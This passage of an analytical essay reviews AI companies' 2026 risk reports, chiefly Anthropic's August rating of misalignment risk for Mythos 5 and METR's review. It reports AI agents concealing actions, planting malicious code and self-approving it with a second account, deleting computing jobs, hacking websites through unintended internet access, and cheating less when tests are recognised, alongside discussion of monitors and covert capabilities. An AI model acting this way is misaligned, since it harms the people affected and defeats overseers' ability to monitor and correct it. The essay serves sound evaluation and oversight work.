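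Later models made that harder. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of it had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic still saw no dangerous, coherent goals in the model. In a document on its next model, Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the main text, and corrected the summary on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the rating itself had changed to "low".

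### Why the rating changed in August

The main reason was a test of Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access allowed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July, using several models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change.

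These results count against any argument that relies on the model's good inclinations, but they don't show how often Mythos 5 would behave as it did in the test in ordinary use, when its safeguards are on. Anthropic hadn't yet examined the test records when it published. It thought its formal arguments probably still supported calling the risk "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

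The two sabotage ratings also cover slightly different things. In February, Anthropic included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In August, it renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and, as thezvi points out, excluded honest mistakes. The rating rose even though the category had narrowed. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its agents had deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive system. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, though it has no record to confirm this. If Anthropic is right, the new category would exclude this accident, however much damage it did.

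### How the August model works

Anthropic starts with all the catastrophic harm it would expect from misaligned behaviour with its safeguards in place. It sets aside deliberately engineered misalignment, and harm by any route other than the eight it lists, arguing that both risks are low. That leaves misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm by one of those eight routes. A model might undermine safety research by holding back effort or by targeted interference. It might plant flaws in code or training data to help later models. It might escape, or run unnoticed inside the company. Or it might undermine other AI developers or governments.

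Anthropic then divides the remaining risk by what it knows. "Known" misalignment is the sort it already has reason to think exists, such as cheating to finish a task. The unknown sort could be pervasive, appearing in a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in a few that testing might miss. For each one,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

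Anthropic gives its answers in words. The percentages in the table are invented to show how the calculation works, and "harm" means the chance of a catastrophe if nothing prevents it.

| Misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (100%) | Low (0.1%) | Low (10%) | 0.01% |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (0.1%) | Not rated (50%) | Somewhat low (40%) | 0.02% |
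| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (2%) | Low when combined with chance (5%) | Low (10%) | 0.01% |

With these numbers, the total is 0.04%. Most of the ratings, however, also depend on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain them. A long search that finds no dangerous plans is good evidence that there are none if the models lack this ability, but weak evidence if they have it. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail in that case.

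If the claim is false, pervasive misalignment might have a 2% chance of existing, and safeguards might miss 90% of the harm. For context-dependent misalignment, the figures might be 5% and 80%. The total risk would then be about 1.1%, nearly 28 times as high as if the claim were true. Someone who is 95% sure of the claim should therefore put the risk at about 0.09%, with more than half of that coming from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong. Multiplying the terms as if they were unrelated would miss this, just as it would miss the shared causes in Carlsmith's chain of premises.

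Anthropic supports the claim with tests in which its models were bad at hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice if a model misbehaved. Even a model that is bad at hiding its actions can go unnoticed if nobody checks them. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it searched its old records after OpenAI's break-in.

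Models' written reasoning has also become less reliable as evidence. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let this reasoning influence rewards in about 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. This can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and Anthropic believes it made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor.

thezvi's main objection is to the list of eight routes. Showing that a company has dealt with eight dangers it thought of in advance says little about one it didn't think of. OpenAI's break-in in July, for instance, grew out of attempts to cheat on a task, not out of a plan to sabotage anything. He agrees that a catastrophe in the near term is unlikely, but he would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

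### METR's review of the February report

In March, METR (2026), an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 with access to an unredacted copy. It then reviewed a separate February section on automated research, in which Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe at "very low". METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the evidence in the report didn't establish it.

Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even its entry-level researchers. Its usual tests had become too easy to settle the matter, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the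 survey defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore couldn't distinguish employees who thought the chance was 40% from those who thought it was one in a thousand.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, so any pressure to reconsider could only lower the result. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out. Based on its own research on programmers, METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

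Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could still become dangerously fast without full automation if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. It thought this step was probably right, but Anthropic had only asserted it.

METR wrote two versions of its review because Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. In the first, METR objected that Anthropic had written that none of the five employees thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. The updated review drops this complaint because METR expected a correction, but it keeps the objections to the reasoning and the overall verdict.

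METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. That kind of evidence doesn't exist yet when a company is deciding whether to start using a new model internally, and it will never exist for a model that the company doesn't release.

### OpenAI's safety cases

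Anthropic's reports cover several months of a company's past activities. A safety case is supposed to be made before a particular activity, such as a training run. One advantage of a safety case is that it has to state its assumptions, so people can check them before the activity starts and, if something goes wrong, find the faulty one afterwards.

OpenAI's case for the training run that went wrong in September shows both the value and the weakness of the method. The argument may have been logical, but it relied on the false assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Anthropic made a similar mistake about its biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in them. Anthropic's February risk rating for known kinds of weapon covered part of that period, and the company later raised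 it from "very low" to "low". A review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse.

The companies also differ in what they assess. Anthropic's reports cover its internal models as well as those it sells. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also began to rewrite its safety rules at the time of its first pause in August. Documents with such different scopes make it hard to compare the companies' actual safety. METR's study of four companies doesn't help much either, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them.

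### The limits of self-assessment

A company that rates its own models has a financial interest in the result. It also chooses which threats to consider, which tests to run and how to word the scale. But Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing failures that a company set on looking safe would probably have kept quiet. thezvi counts the disclosures modestly in Anthropic's favour, provided it isn't holding back anything worse, which outsiders can't check.

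Independent review is still weak. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review, though it didn't use that right or remove anything. In April, a trust that helps govern Anthropic gained the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic (2026), but it didn't request one for the August report. In the study of four companies, METR gave up less control over publication, but any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It says its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, and one reader remarked that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

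Tests lose their value as models improve, because when every new model gets nearly full marks, a high score can't show whether the latest is slightly or vastly better. The August report describes an unreleased "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable overall than Mythos 5. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026), Anthropic admits that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

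Anthropic has built a harder test from problems its researchers had already solved. Mythos 5 found the underlying cause in 50.3% of them and Model 2 in 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test can still measure improvement, but another gain of 12.5 points would close more than half of the gap between Model 2's score and 85%.

Models can also recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected before release. When Anthropic trained a model to cheat, the model cheated much less if told that the test was about cheating. Anthropic thinks the problem only partly undermines its assessments. That may be right for most models, but the results are least reliable for models with dangerous tendencies, the most important ones to identify, because they have the most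 reason to behave well in a test.

Reports also go out of date quickly. The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, before the company released Opus 5, and Anthropic plans to publish a new report only every three to six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months.

The rating for automated research may already be too low. Anthropic's warning threshold is reached when AI itself doubles the pace of AI progress. Webull reported that in August, Anthropic didn't believe it had reached this point. But in October, METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues attributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI. The uncertainty is wide enough that Anthropic might already have passed the threshold. Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning, not as proof that a catastrophe is close.

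### What "low" means

Anthropic hasn't attached a probability to "low" or "very low" for misalignment, so nobody can say how much the August change moved the risk, or compare "low" directly with the 5% from the survey of researchers or the 0.38% from the superforecasters. The rating is Anthropic's judgement that the models it had in mid-July were unlikely to cause or seriously contribute to a catastrophe by the routes it considered. That judgement deserves some trust because METR also found that present systems lack the abilities needed for the worst outcomes, as did Bengio and colleagues, though both looked at earlier models.

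The four threats don't include cyberattacks, even though cyberattacks were the main reason for the change. They also leave out a gradual loss of human influence, which would be hard to assess one model at a time.

The rating also doesn't represent the whole industry. Anthropic estimates industry-wide risk by assuming that every developer has models and practices like its own. Gray Swan's cheating rates, which ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, suggest that developers differ a great deal.

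Anthropic also concludes that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society. This conclusion depends on the risk, on how much good Anthropic's models do, and on whether a less careful company would take its place, so people who accept the risk rating can still reject the conclusion.

A low rating for present models is also consistent with a high forecast for the future, so Hubinger could call today's risk low and still put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Suppose "low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this year, and the risk grew by half every year as models improved. The chance of a catastrophe over ten years would be about 11%, though the annual risk would stay below 0.4% for the first four years.
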